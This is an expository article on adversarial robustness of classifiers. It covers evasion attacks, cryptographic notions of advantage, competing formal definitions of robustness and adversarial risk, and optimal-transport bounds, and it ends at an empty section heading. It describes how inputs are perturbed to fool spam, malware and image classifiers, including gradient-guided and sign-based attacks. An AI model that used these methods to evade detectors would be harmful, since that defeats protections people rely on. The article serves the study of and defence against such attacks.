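# Adversarial advantage and robustness guarantees for classifiers under perturbation

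## Classifiers, perturbed inputs and the idea of advantage

Adversarial robustness is the study of how well a classifier keeps working when someone deliberately alters its inputs. A classifier is an algorithm that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as a number for a handwritten digit, or "malicious" or "legitimate" for a PDF file. Its error rate is the share of inputs it labels wrongly. Developers estimate that rate on a test set of labelled inputs kept out of training. The estimate holds in use only if new inputs come from the same source as the test set. Someone who rewrites a spam email until it gets through the filter breaks this condition, so a filter that mislabels 1% of ordinary mail may mislabel nearly everything this sender writes.

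Cryptographers have long studied such adversaries. They measure an adversary by its advantage, meaning how much better than guessing it does in a precisely defined game. Some theorists working on robust classification have adopted both this measure and the style of proof that comes with it.

### Adversarial examples

Two papers from 2013 state the problem in a form that is still recognisable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first released in 2013) studies an adversary who leaves the training data alone and changes a malicious sample until the trained classifier accepts it as legitimate. The classifiers compute a score for each sample and flag it as malicious if the score is zero or higher. At each step, the attack changes the sample in the direction that lowers the score fastest, while staying within a fixed distance of the original.

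They tried this attack on a detector of malicious PDF files that counts how often certain keywords occur. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing an embedded object tends to corrupt the file. Against a linear classifier, which adds up weighted keyword counts, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade detection. An attacker without access to the trained model did nearly as well by using it to label 100 samples and training a copy on them.

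In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found a similar weakness in image recognition and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean length, that made the classifier label x + r as l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. They found a barely visible change for every network and every image they tried. AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network of the time, labelled a randomly chosen set of altered pictures as ostriches.

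Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, with pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced a network's accuracy to zero when the optimiser computed them for that network. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%. A classifier can therefore pass a demanding noise test and still fail on every input that an adversary has prepared. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one and intended to cause a wrong output.

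### Metric and budget

Proofs about small perturbations need a definition of "small". A metric assigns a distance to every pair of inputs, and the budget is the largest distance by which the adversary may move an input. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* that the task is ill-defined if the adversary may replace an input of one class with a genuine input of the other, since any good classifier ought to report the new class.

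Several metrics are in common use. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, the maximum norm takes the largest change to any single pixel, and the Hamming distance counts the positions where two inputs differ.

A small example with two classes shows how a budget works. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model multiplies each of an image's 784 pixel values by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies the image by the sign of the total. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered images.

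With a budget of 0.25 in the maximum norm, the adversary may move every pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. Its best move is to shift each pixel by the full 0.25, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's weight, so that every shift pushes the total towards the wrong digit. Each pixel contributes only a little, but with 784 pixels and weights of average size m, the total moves by 0.25 × 784 × m, or 196m. The error rate rose to 99%, although people, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, read such images without difficulty. No other perturbation within the budget does more damage to this simple model, so 99% is its worst-case error rate. For a deep network, the same method only approximates the best attack, and a better one may exist.

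The figure of 0.25 means little without its metric. Biggio and colleagues also attacked a classifier of 3s and 7s, limiting the Manhattan distance to about 19.6 on the same pixel scale. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a Manhattan distance of 196, ten times that limit. They held that the distance should reflect the adversary's effort, for instance the number of words a spammer can change before the message loses its meaning. Choosing a metric is harder for images. A person may overlook a few changed pixels or a slight shift or rotation of the whole picture, and Döttling and colleagues argue that no single metric captures all of these. Any robustness guarantee covers one metric and one limit (or a stated family of them), and it may fail under another metric that a human observer would find just as reasonable.

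### The distinguishing game

Encryption supplies the model for measuring success against guessing. An encryption scheme turns a message into a ciphertext that only the holder of a secret key can read. In a public-key scheme anyone can encrypt, using a second key that the holder publishes. Suppose that the message is a single bit, 0 or 1. Cryptographers define security through a game between an adversary and a challenger, who acts as an honest referee:

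1. The challenger generates a secret key and a public key, and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin to choose a bit b.
3. The challenger encrypts b and sends the adversary the ciphertext.
4. The adversary computes for as long as its resources allow, then outputs a guess b′. It wins if b′ = b.

The public key lets the adversary encrypt 0 and 1 and compare the results with the ciphertext it received. A secure scheme must therefore use fresh randomness for each encryption, so that the same bit has a great many possible ciphertexts. An adversary that ignores the ciphertext and flips a coin wins half the time, so a success probability of 1/2 counts as zero advantage.

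Authors put this on different scales. Write p1 for the probability that the adversary outputs 1 when b is 1, and p0 for the probability that it outputs 1 when b is 0. Since the coin is fair,

Pr(b′ = b) = ½·p1 + ½·(1 − p0) = ½ + ½·(p1 − p0).

An adversary with p1 = 0.8 and p0 = 0.4 succeeds with probability 0.7. Its advantage is 0.2 when measured as success probability minus 1/2. Some authors double this so that the scale ends at 1, and report 0.4. Others report the absolute difference between the two output probabilities, which is also 0.4. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, show that the factor of 2 between the bit-guessing measure and the absolute difference holds for any security property that can be defined by a pair of experiments.

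| p1 | p0 | Success | Success minus 1/2 | Twice that | Absolute difference of p1 and p0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The last row shows why cryptographers usually drop the sign. An adversary that is wrong 70% of the time has learned something about the bit, because it can reverse its answers and be right 70% of the time. For a classifier under attack, we need to keep the sign. If 3s and 7s are equally frequent, the model of Goodfellow and colleagues has an advantage of 0.484 on clean images and −0.49 on altered ones. Reversing its answers would make it right on most of the altered images but wrong on most of the clean ones, and the adversary would then choose different perturbations anyway.

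For a classifier with two equally likely classes, Döttling and colleagues define advantage as the probability of a correct answer minus 1/2, so it ranges from −1/2 to 1/2. Distinguishing advantage is the absolute difference between two output probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1.

### Total variation distance

The best distinguishing advantage an adversary with unlimited computing power can achieve is the total variation distance, also called the statistical distance, between the two distributions it has to tell apart. For distributions U and R over a finite set, this distance is half the sum of |U(x) − R(x)| over all x (Karpman, 2023, *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography*).

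Suppose there are three possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under U, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under R. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and half their sum gives a distance of 0.3. The best distinguisher picks whichever source makes the observed outcome more likely, as the lecture slides *Computational Indistinguishability* (2010) derive from the Neyman–Pearson theorem, a standard result about statistical tests. It outputs 1 on the first outcome and 0 on the third, and its answer on the second makes no difference. If it outputs 0 on the second, it outputs 1 with probability 0.5 under U and 0.2 under R, a difference of 0.3. The formula halves the sum because both distributions sum to 1, so whatever U has in excess on some outcomes, R has in excess on others, and the full sum counts that amount twice.

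A classifier's advantage is at most half the distance between the two classes. No classifier, whatever its size or training, can therefore have an advantage above 0.15 on this pair, which corresponds to a success rate of 65%.

For public-key encryption in which decryption never errs, the same calculation gives a total variation distance of 1, because no ciphertext can stand for both 0 and 1 and so the two distributions do not overlap. An adversary with unlimited computing power could encrypt 0 with every possible choice of the random bits and check whether the challenger's ciphertext appears. The message stays hidden only because this search takes too much computation.

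### Negligible advantage, feasible computation and reductions

To define security in terms of an adversary's computational limits, cryptographers give each scheme a security parameter n, which typically governs the length of the keys. An adversary is efficient if it runs in probabilistic polynomial time, meaning that it may make random choices and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial in n. Formally, a function f is negligible if for every c > 0 there is an n₀ such that |f(n)| < 1/nᶜ for all n > n₀. The functions 2⁻ⁿ and 2 to the power −√n are negligible, while 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. A scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has negligible advantage.

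These definitions describe what happens as n grows, and they can mislead about any particular n. At n = 128, the "non-negligible" 1/n¹⁰⁰ equals 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, far below the "negligible" 2⁻ⁿ, which becomes smaller only when n is close to 1,000. Boneh and Shoup warn that the formal terms model the intuitive ones "only very crudely". Informally, they suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as a possible upper limit on feasible attacks, and treat an advantage of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ as too small to worry about. Concrete security instead bounds the advantage by an explicit formula in the adversary's running time and other resources.

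No one knows how to prove unconditionally that a public-key scheme resists every efficient adversary. Security proofs are therefore conditional. They work by reduction, showing how to convert any successful attack on the new construction into a successful attack on something that cryptographers already believe is hard to break. For example, in a classification problem from Döttling and colleagues, a sample of class b is a list of ciphertexts, each encrypting b under its own public key. Suppose each list has three ciphertexts and some efficient algorithm A, without any secret key, tells class 0 from class 1 with distinguishing advantage δ.

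An algorithm B can then use A to attack the encryption scheme itself. B receives a public key and a ciphertext c of an unknown bit. It puts c at one of the three positions, chosen at random, and generates keys of its own for the other two. Positions before c get an encryption of 1, positions after it an encryption of 0. B passes the list to A and adopts A's answer. (If A first needs labelled examples to learn from, B can make them, since encrypting takes only public keys.)

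When c encrypts 0, the list stands for 000, 100 or 110, each with probability one third. When c encrypts 1, it stands for 100, 110 or 111, again with probability one third each. The mixed lists are equally likely in both cases, so they cancel when we subtract the output probabilities, leaving a third of the gap between 111 and 000. B's distinguishing advantage is therefore δ/3. If δ were non-negligible, δ/3 would be too, and B would break a scheme we assumed to be secure. So no efficient A of this kind exists. With a thousand ciphertexts in the list, the same argument gives B an advantage of only δ/1000. This loss is irrelevant to the asymptotic definition but matters when choosing an actual key length.

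Proofs about classifiers also use error-correcting codes, which add enough redundancy to a message that a decoder can recover it exactly even after an adversary changes a limited number of symbols.

### The classifier as distinguisher

An algorithm that sorts those lists into class 0 and class 1 is both a classifier and an attacker on the encryption. In both roles it plays the same game, in which a challenger picks a random bit b and draws a sample from class b, and the algorithm guesses b. Robust classification adds a perturbation adversary, an algorithm that alters the sample within the budget before the classifier receives it. Definitions differ on how much the classifier must preserve after this change, and strong robustness requires more than weak robustness.

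In encryption, the distinguisher is the adversary, so its advantage should be close to zero. A classifier is also a distinguisher, but its advantage should stay high even after an adversary perturbs the input.

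## How advantage is defined when inputs are perturbed

When an adversary can alter samples, a definition of robustness must specify what the adversary receives, how far it can move a sample, and how much advantage the classifier must keep. Döttling and colleagues define two versions, strong and weak robustness. Other theorists instead count the adversary's successes, as cryptographers do when studying forged signatures. The two approaches often describe the same events on different scales, but they differ when a classifier can abstain or when a small change can alter the true label.

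### Advantage without and with an attack

Döttling and colleagues specify where the samples and the classifier come from. A generator first produces a secret state, which a sampler uses to draw samples of either class. In their encryption problem, the state holds the keys. A learning algorithm receives labelled samples and produces a model, and the classifier C uses this model to assign a class to new samples. In symbols, its advantage on a sample x of a random class b is

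Adv(C) = Pr[C(x) = b] − 1/2.

For k equally likely classes, advantage is accuracy minus 1/k, so a classifier that identifies ten equally frequent digits with 60% accuracy has an advantage of 0.5.

A perturbation adversary A now replaces x with an altered sample A(x). The classifier still has to name the class from which the original sample came, and its advantage under attack is

Adv_A(C) = Pr[C(A(x)) = b] − 1/2.

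The probability of a correct answer is 1 minus the error rate, so the advantage under attack equals 1/2 minus the error rate under attack. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of genuine samples right and three adversaries reduce its accuracy to 60%, 50% and 20%.

| Situation | Accuracy | Error rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mild attack | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Stronger attack | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
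| Strongest attack | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.30 |

Under the mild attack, the output still carries some information about the class. At an accuracy of 0.50 the classifier does no better than a coin flip, and at 0.20 it does much worse. If no allowed adversary does more damage than the one in the last row, the classifier's guaranteed advantage is −0.30. In general, the guaranteed advantage is 1/2 minus the adversarial risk, which is the highest error rate that any allowed adversary can cause. A single attack gives only an upper bound on the guaranteed advantage, since a stronger attack may exist.

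The baseline of 1/2 is appropriate only because a fair coin chooses the class. If 90% of a mailbox is legitimate, a filter that accepts every message has an accuracy of 0.9, and subtracting 1/2 would give it an advantage of 0.4 even though it ignores its input. In the balanced game, the same filter has an advantage of 0, and no perturbation can lower it because the filter's output doesn't depend on the message. A guarantee must therefore put a positive lower bound on the advantage to show that a classifier still uses its input under attack.

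### Strong robustness

Definition 8 in the paper by Döttling and colleagues makes such a lower bound a property of a learning task. It builds on the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, a standard framework in learning theory. In that model, a task is (ε, δ)-learnable if an efficient learner produces, with probability above 1 − δ, a model whose advantage exceeds ε. The δ allows for unlucky training data. The robust version requires an efficient learner and classifier such that, for every efficient adversary that keeps to its budget, the advantage under attack is at least ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the secret state and the training.

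The adversary in this definition receives the secret state, the class b and the sample, and it can test altered samples on the classifier as often as its running time permits. In the encryption problem, it could decrypt every ciphertext. It does not receive the model itself, so the definition does not directly cover an attacker who has copied the model and can inspect its parameters.

The distance between x and A(x) must be strictly smaller than the budget B, and the paper rescales the metric so that B is 1. Other papers allow a distance of at most B. For Hamming distance, a budget of 5 permits changes to four positions under the first definition and five under the second.

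An adversary defeats strong robustness as soon as it pushes the classifier's advantage below ε, even if it doesn't reverse the classifier's answers. For a guarantee of ε = 0.2, the mild attack in the table is enough, although the classifier still gives the right answer 60% of the time.

### Weak robustness

Weak robustness, in Definition 9, sets the adversary a harder task. It must make altered samples of one class pass for genuine samples of the other. For a target class b, write p for the probability that the classifier outputs b on a genuine sample of class b, and q for the probability that it outputs b on an altered sample of the other class. A task is weakly robustly learnable with parameters (ε, δ, γ, η) if an efficient learner and classifier meet two conditions:

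1. They learn the task in the ordinary sense, with an advantage above ε except with probability at most δ.
2. For every efficient adversary and both values of b, |p − q| > γ, except with probability η over the secret state and the training.

The parameter η is typically negligible. The second condition treats the classifier as a distinguisher between genuine members of a class and impostors, and γ is a lower bound on its distinguishing advantage. Without an attack, p − q is exactly twice the classifier's ordinary advantage. At 95% accuracy in both classes, p − q is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

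In Definition 9, the adversary receives only the sample and query access to the classifier. Not being told the class does not weaken it, because the condition must hold for each value of b separately, and one can design an adversary for a single target class. However, it does lose access to the secret state. The definition also omits the adversary's budget, which must carry over from the surrounding text because no classifier could satisfy the definition against an unlimited adversary.

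### From strong to weak robustness, and why not back

If a classifier keeps an advantage of at least e against every adversary in the strong game, its gap p − q in the weak game is at least 2e under the same budget. To see this, take any adversary A from the weak game and build a new one that applies A to samples of class 1 − b and leaves samples of class b alone. The strong game permits this, because its adversary learns the class. Half of all samples are then genuine members of class b, which the classifier gets right with probability p. The other half are altered, and the classifier gets them right with probability 1 − q. Hence

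½·p + ½·(1 − q) − ½ ≥ e, and so p − q ≥ 2e.

A classifier that keeps an advantage of 0.2 under every attack therefore has a gap of at least 0.4. The ordinary learning condition follows as well, from an adversary that changes nothing. (Definition 9 uses strict inequalities, so γ must lie slightly below 2e. If η has to be negligible, so does the failure probability δ in the strong definition.)

Weak robustness does not imply strong robustness. For example, a classifier might label 95% of genuine samples correctly in each class, while the best attack on either class succeeds 60% of the time. The weak game compares attacked samples of one class with untouched samples of the other, so the gap is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and the classifier is weakly robust for any γ below 0.35. In the strong game, the adversary can attack both classes, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.40 and its advantage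 to −0.10.

Averaged over the two classes, p is 1/2 plus the ordinary advantage, and q is the error rate under attack. So for adversaries of the weak kind, the advantage under attack exceeds γ minus the ordinary advantage. In the example, this lower bound is 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10, and γ would have to exceed 0.45 before weak robustness guaranteed an answer better than a coin toss.

Definition 9 covers every efficient adversary, so a classifier that one attack always fools still fails the definition, even though the gap is measured as an absolute value. Suppose p is 0.95 and an attack fools the classifier every time. Then q is 1 and |p − q| is 0.05, which passes against that attack for γ = 0.04. A poorer classifier with p = 0.60 would have a larger gap of 0.40. But an adversary can also alter only some of its samples. Without an attack, the first classifier assigns 5% of samples from the other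 class to class b. If the adversary alters a share t of its samples and always succeeds on those, q is 0.05 + 0.95t. This equals 0.95 when t is 18/19, so an adversary that leaves about one sample in nineteen unaltered reduces the gap to zero.

The same mixture exists whenever q is below p without an attack and some attack pushes q above p. A classifier with a positive ordinary advantage can therefore pass only if p exceeds q by more than γ against every adversary, so the absolute value makes no difference. The adversary must randomise to use this mixture, but randomising does not help it increase the ordinary error rate under attack. Pydi and Jog (2021) prove in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that, under mild technical conditions, some fixed rule for moving each point raises that error rate as much as any randomised adversary can.

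The two notions differ even more when the classifier has a third output. Döttling and colleagues motivate weak robustness with classifiers that include outlier detection. If such a classifier flags every altered sample as an outlier, it never outputs the original class, and its advantage under attack is −1/2, the lowest possible value. In the weak game, the same behaviour makes q zero and the gap as large as it can be. In their informal overview, however, they count an attacker who reliably triggers the outlier output as successful in the weak setting, and compare this to flooding a server with requests. The formula in Definition 9 implies the opposite, and refusing to answer counts against the classifier only under the strong definition.

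Strong robustness implies weak robustness, so a positive result is stronger if it establishes strong robustness, and an impossibility result is stronger if it rules out weak robustness. Döttling and colleagues give constructions that are strongly robust, and their theorem on metrics chosen after training rules out even weak robustness for small models.

### Evasion as a search game

A classifier choosing between two classes can reach a success rate of 1/2 by tossing a coin. Its opponent has no such fallback, because it must produce a particular input that lies within the budget and also leads the classifier astray. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define robustness from the opponent's side, through a game between a challenger and an adversary:

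1. The challenger draws labelled examples, runs the learning algorithm on them and obtains a classifier h.
2. It draws one more example, x with label y, and sends both to the adversary.
3. The adversary may query h and draw further examples from the same distribution. It then outputs an input x′.

The classifier may output either a label or a special symbol, ⋆, that signals suspected tampering. If the adversary returns x unchanged, it wins when h(x) differs from y. If it returns a different input x′, it wins when x′ lies within the budget and h(x′) is neither the correct label nor ⋆.

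Without the separate rule for unchanged inputs, a classifier that answers ⋆ to everything would have a risk under attack of 0, because no adversary could succeed against it. Yet such a classifier is useless, and its ordinary error rate is 1. With both rules, ⋆ counts as an error on an unchanged input and as a successful defence on a changed one.

In Definition 2, adversarial risk is the highest winning probability of any adversary in a stated class, such as those that can make at most b changes, or those that must also stay within a given circuit size. An adversary that always returns x unchanged wins as often as the classifier errs on ordinary inputs, so the adversarial risk is never below the ordinary error rate.

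Definition 3 adds a limit on the adversary's computation. A learner is computationally robust with risk at most R(n) if every adversary of polynomial size wins with probability at most R(n) plus a negligible term. The published formula omits the plus sign, but it appears in Claim 11, where Garg and colleagues prove such a bound. If the formula were read as a product, the risk would have to be negligible. That is impossible for a classifier with an ordinary error rate of, say, 5%, because an adversary that leaves the input unchanged already wins at that rate.

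The closest cryptographic analogue to a game with perturbed inputs is the game for digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can compute a message's signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. The adversary may request signatures on messages of its choice, and it wins by producing a valid signature on a message it did not ask about. Guessing almost never works, so the definition requires the winning probability itself to be negligible. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, makes the same distinction between games in which the adversary guesses a bit and games in which it has to achieve something specific. In the second kind, the bound applies to the success probability without subtracting 1/2.

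In evasion, as in forgery, the adversary searches for an object with certain properties. The baseline for forgery is zero, but for evasion it is the classifier's ordinary error rate, because an input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a win without any perturbation. The mild attack described earlier raises the error rate from 5% to 40%, so its excess success over this baseline is 0.35. Measured against a coin flip, its score would be −0.10, which makes the attack look worse than useless despite the increase in errors.

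The baseline drops to zero if the game starts from an input that the classifier gets right. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) fixes such an input x in advance, and the adversary must find a permitted perturbation of x for which the output is neither the original prediction nor an abstain label. The classifier is secure for x if, with high probability over its construction, the adversary cannot find one. This definition separates errors the adversary causes from the classifier's ordinary mistakes, but the guarantee covers only one input and must be combined with the ordinary error rate to draw conclusions about overall accuracy.

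In the game of Garg and colleagues, if there are two equally likely classes and the classifier cannot answer ⋆, the adversary wins exactly when the classifier is wrong. The defender's best attainable advantage is therefore again 1/2 minus the adversarial risk. If the classifier can answer ⋆, low adversarial risk no longer implies strong robustness. Their signature-based classifier, for example, relies on answering ⋆ to reject tampered inputs.

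Low adversarial risk still implies weak robustness. Suppose again that an adversary attacks only one class. It wins with probability ½·(1 − p) on the untouched half and at least ½·q on the attacked half. If this total is at most R, then p − q is at least 1 − 2R. A classifier with an adversarial risk of 5% therefore has a gap p − q of at least 0.90, even if it abstains on every altered input.

The two frameworks also treat unlucky training runs differently. Suppose one learner produces a perfectly robust model 90% of the time and a model that every attack fools the other 10%. A second learner always produces a model that attacks can fool on 10% of inputs. Both have an adversarial risk of 0.10, because Garg and colleagues include training in the game that defines this probability. Definition 8 separates them. The first learner satisfies it with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, and the second with ε = 0.4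 and δ = 0. Garg and colleagues mention that one can recast their definition in the PAC form, which would distinguish the two learners.

### What the adversary sees and who moves last

In Garg and colleagues' game, the challenger runs efficiently if the learner is efficient and the distribution can be sampled efficiently. Anyone who claims to have broken the classifier can then prove it by playing the game and winning noticeably more often than R(n). Cryptographers call such a security claim falsifiable.

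The basic adversary is given the label of x and can otherwise only query the classifier. A stronger one could also ask for the true label of any input, or inspect the classifier's internals. A proof may apply to one of these adversaries but not another. For example, the guarantee in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* assumes that users never see the intermediate values of the computation, and it accounts for both the number of queries and the running time.

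*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) represents these choices as flags in the game. One flag lets the adversary see the trained model, another lets it query the model, and two more let it insert material during training or use. The adversary wins if it makes a stated condition true. The framework covers attacks on prompts and context as well as altered inputs, so an evasion game for a classifier is one combination of flag settings and a winning condition.

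The order of moves also matters. In Definition 8 the learner moves first, and the adversary can adapt to the finished classifier by querying it. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) reverses this order to define tasks that are hard to classify robustly. A single efficient perturbation adversary must succeed against every efficient classifier, including those designed with that adversary in mind. This requires much more of the adversary than fooling one given classifier through queries. The paper uses this stronger requirement to derive cryptography from the hardness of robust classification, and leaves open whether the weaker one would suffice.

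### Which answer counts as wrong

All the definitions so far compare the output on the altered input with the class of the original one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in use. Let c(x) be the true label of x and h(x) the classifier's prediction. An altered input x′ may count as a success for the adversary if h(x′) differs from:

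- c(x), the original label, which they call the corrupted-instance condition;
- h(x), the original prediction, which they call the prediction-change condition;
- c(x′), the true label of the altered input, which they call the error-region condition.

The definitions can disagree even on two-bit inputs. Suppose the true label is 1 only when both bits are 1, the classifier outputs the first bit, and the adversary may flip one bit. Without perturbation, the classifier is wrong on 10 and right on the other three inputs.

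| Change | c(x) | h(x) | c(x′) | h(x′) | Differs from original label | Differs from original prediction | Differs from true label of x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 → 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 01 → 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 11 → 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| 10 → 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | yes | no |
| 10 → 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | no |

Changing the input from 01 to 11 changes its true label, and the classifier's prediction changes correctly to match, but two of the three conditions still count this as a successful attack. Changing 11 to 10 also changes the true label, but the prediction stays the same, and only the error-region condition counts the resulting error as a success. The classifier is wrong on 10 and right on 00, yet changing 10 to 00 counts as a success under the prediction-change condition.

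If all four inputs are equally likely and the adversary may flip at most one bit, the adversarial risk is 1 under the original-label and original-prediction conditions. It is 3/4 under the error-region condition, because an adversary starting from 01 cannot reach the one input the classifier gets wrong with a single flip.

The corrupted-instance and error-region conditions agree if no permitted change alters the true label. The prediction-change condition also agrees with them if the classifier is right on the original input. Both assumptions are often reasonable for small changes to photographs, and Diochnos and colleagues accept that the definitions may then coincide. The first assumption fails for simple logical functions. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of parity, where the label depends on whether the number of ones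 in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so even a classifier identical to the truth has an adversarial risk of 1 under the corrupted-instance condition. Its risk under the error-region condition is 0, no matter how many bits the adversary may flip.

The disagreement can also be large for an imperfect classifier. Diochnos and colleagues studied conjunctions, functions that output 1 only if every bit in some chosen set is 1. Suppose the true label depends on 10 bits, and the classifier requires those 10 and another 90. On a random input, about half of the classifier's 100 bits are 0, so changing its prediction takes about 50 flips on average. Setting the zeros among the 10 relevant bits to 1 takes only about five flips. This makes the true label 1, while the classifier almost certainly still outputs 0. The classifier therefore looks very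 robust if we count the flips needed to change its prediction, but fragile if we count those needed to make it wrong. According to Diochnos and colleagues, FIND-S, a classic learning algorithm, produces such overlong conjunctions for many target functions.

Both groups prefer the error-region condition because it never penalises a classifier for being right. Its practical drawback is that it requires the true label of every altered input. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that the corrupted-instance condition requires only the label of the original input, which a labelled data set already contains. They call the error-region condition "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance condition "constant in the ball". Pydi and Jog observe that the field has no agreed definition of adversarial risk. They match up these names and work with the corrupted-instance family, noting that zero risk is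 then possible only if the two classes lie at least twice the budget apart.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, impose the strictest condition. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference, such as human judgement, gives the original and perturbed inputs the same label, and the classifier matches that label on the original input but not on the perturbed one. In the two-bit example, with the true labels as the reference, only the change from 00 to 10 qualifies, so the adversarial risk under this definition is 1/4.

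They set out to examine a claimed conflict between accuracy and robustness. If two inputs within the budget of each other have different true labels, an accurate classifier must label them differently, and it then counts as fragile under the corrupted-instance condition. This can happen with real data, as in the images they reproduce of digits and objects whose true label changed after an adversary altered 4.5% of the pixels.

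With the stricter condition, they prove that the conflict disappears when the reference is Bayes optimal, that is, when it has the lowest possible ordinary error rate. Any classifier that minimises a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial risk is then also Bayes optimal. The proof allows any measurable function as a classifier, so it shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle, but a restricted model may still have to trade one for the other. The conflict can also return if the reference is not Bayes optimal.

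Döttling and colleagues' definition of advantage under attack belongs to the corrupted-instance family, because the correct answer is always the class of the original sample. On the parity task, a perfect classifier would have an advantage of −1/2 if the attacker could flip one bit. The advantage is meaningful only if the attacker's budget is too small to turn a member of one class into a member of the other.

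### Several meanings of "adversarial advantage"

"Adversarial advantage" can refer to at least four quantities, which take different values for the same attack. An example is the classifier whose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.60, combined with a detector that flags 70% of altered inputs and 5% of genuine ones without changing the classifier's answers.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
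| Classifier's advantage under attack | accuracy under attack minus 1/2 | 0.10 |
| Adversary's advantage over a coin | error rate under attack minus 1/2 | −0.10 |
| Adversary's excess success | error rate under attack minus ordinary error rate | 0.35 |
| Detector's distinguishing advantage | absolute difference between the two flagging rates | 0.65 |

Döttling and colleagues define the second quantity in their main text, where an adversary fools a classifier with advantage ε if the classifier outputs the wrong class with probability at least 1/2 + ε. For a two-class classifier without an outlier output, this is the advantage under attack with its sign reversed.

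Excess success is the natural measure of the damage an attack does. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses it as the attacker's payoff in a game where the defender's payoff is the accuracy under attack. Suggala and colleagues also subtract the ordinary error, but they call the result adversarial risk, while most of the other papers use that name for the whole error rate under attack. If an attack raises the error from 5% to 40% without changing any true labels, the adversarial risk is therefore 0.35 under Suggala and colleagues' definition and 0.40 under Garg and colleagues' definition.

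A detector's advantage measures how well it separates genuine inputs from altered ones. It does not measure whether the classifier would label the altered inputs correctly, so a detector can have a high advantage against an attack that does no harm.

Privacy research uses "advantage" for an unrelated quantity. In membership inference, the adversary receives a record and guesses whether it was in a model's training data. Its advantage is usually the rate at which it correctly identifies members minus the rate at which it mistakes other records for members. The adversary does not perturb any inputs, and this quantity implies nothing about the advantage it could gain by perturbing them.

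## The best advantage any classifier can keep under perturbation

Without an attack, the best advantage for two equally likely classes is half the total variation distance between them. Under attack, it is half of a different distance, which shrinks as the adversary's budget grows. Two groups derived this result in 2019 using optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to move one distribution of mass onto another.

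### From total variation to a distance with a budget

P0 and P1 are the distributions of the two classes. A coupling jointly draws a point X0 from P0 and a point X1 from P1. The total variation distance between P0 and P1 is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that X0 and X1 differ.

The earlier example had three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one class and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the other. The best pairing matches 0.2 of the mass on the first outcome, 0.3 on the second and 0.2 on the third. The remaining 0.3 is on the first outcome in one class and on the third in the other, and it equals the total variation distance.

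Now suppose the three outcomes are at the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the adversary can move an input by up to 0.5. The adversary can then move two inputs to the same place if they are at most 1 apart. A new pairing matches mass from one class with mass from the other: 0.2 at 0 with 0, 0.3 at 0 with 1, 0.3 at 1 with 2, and 0.2 at 2 with 2. No pair is more than 1 apart, so the adversary can make the two classes identical by moving both inputs in each pair to their midpoint. The best advantage falls from 0.15 to zero.

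For a budget r and a metric d, the distance that matters is

D_r(P0, P1) = the smallest value of Pr[d(X0, X1) > 2r] over all pairings.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves that the best advantage under attack is exactly ½·D_r, so the lowest possible adversarial risk is ½·(1 − D_r). *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) proves the same formula more simply. At r = 0, D_r is the total variation distance.

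### The proof in both directions

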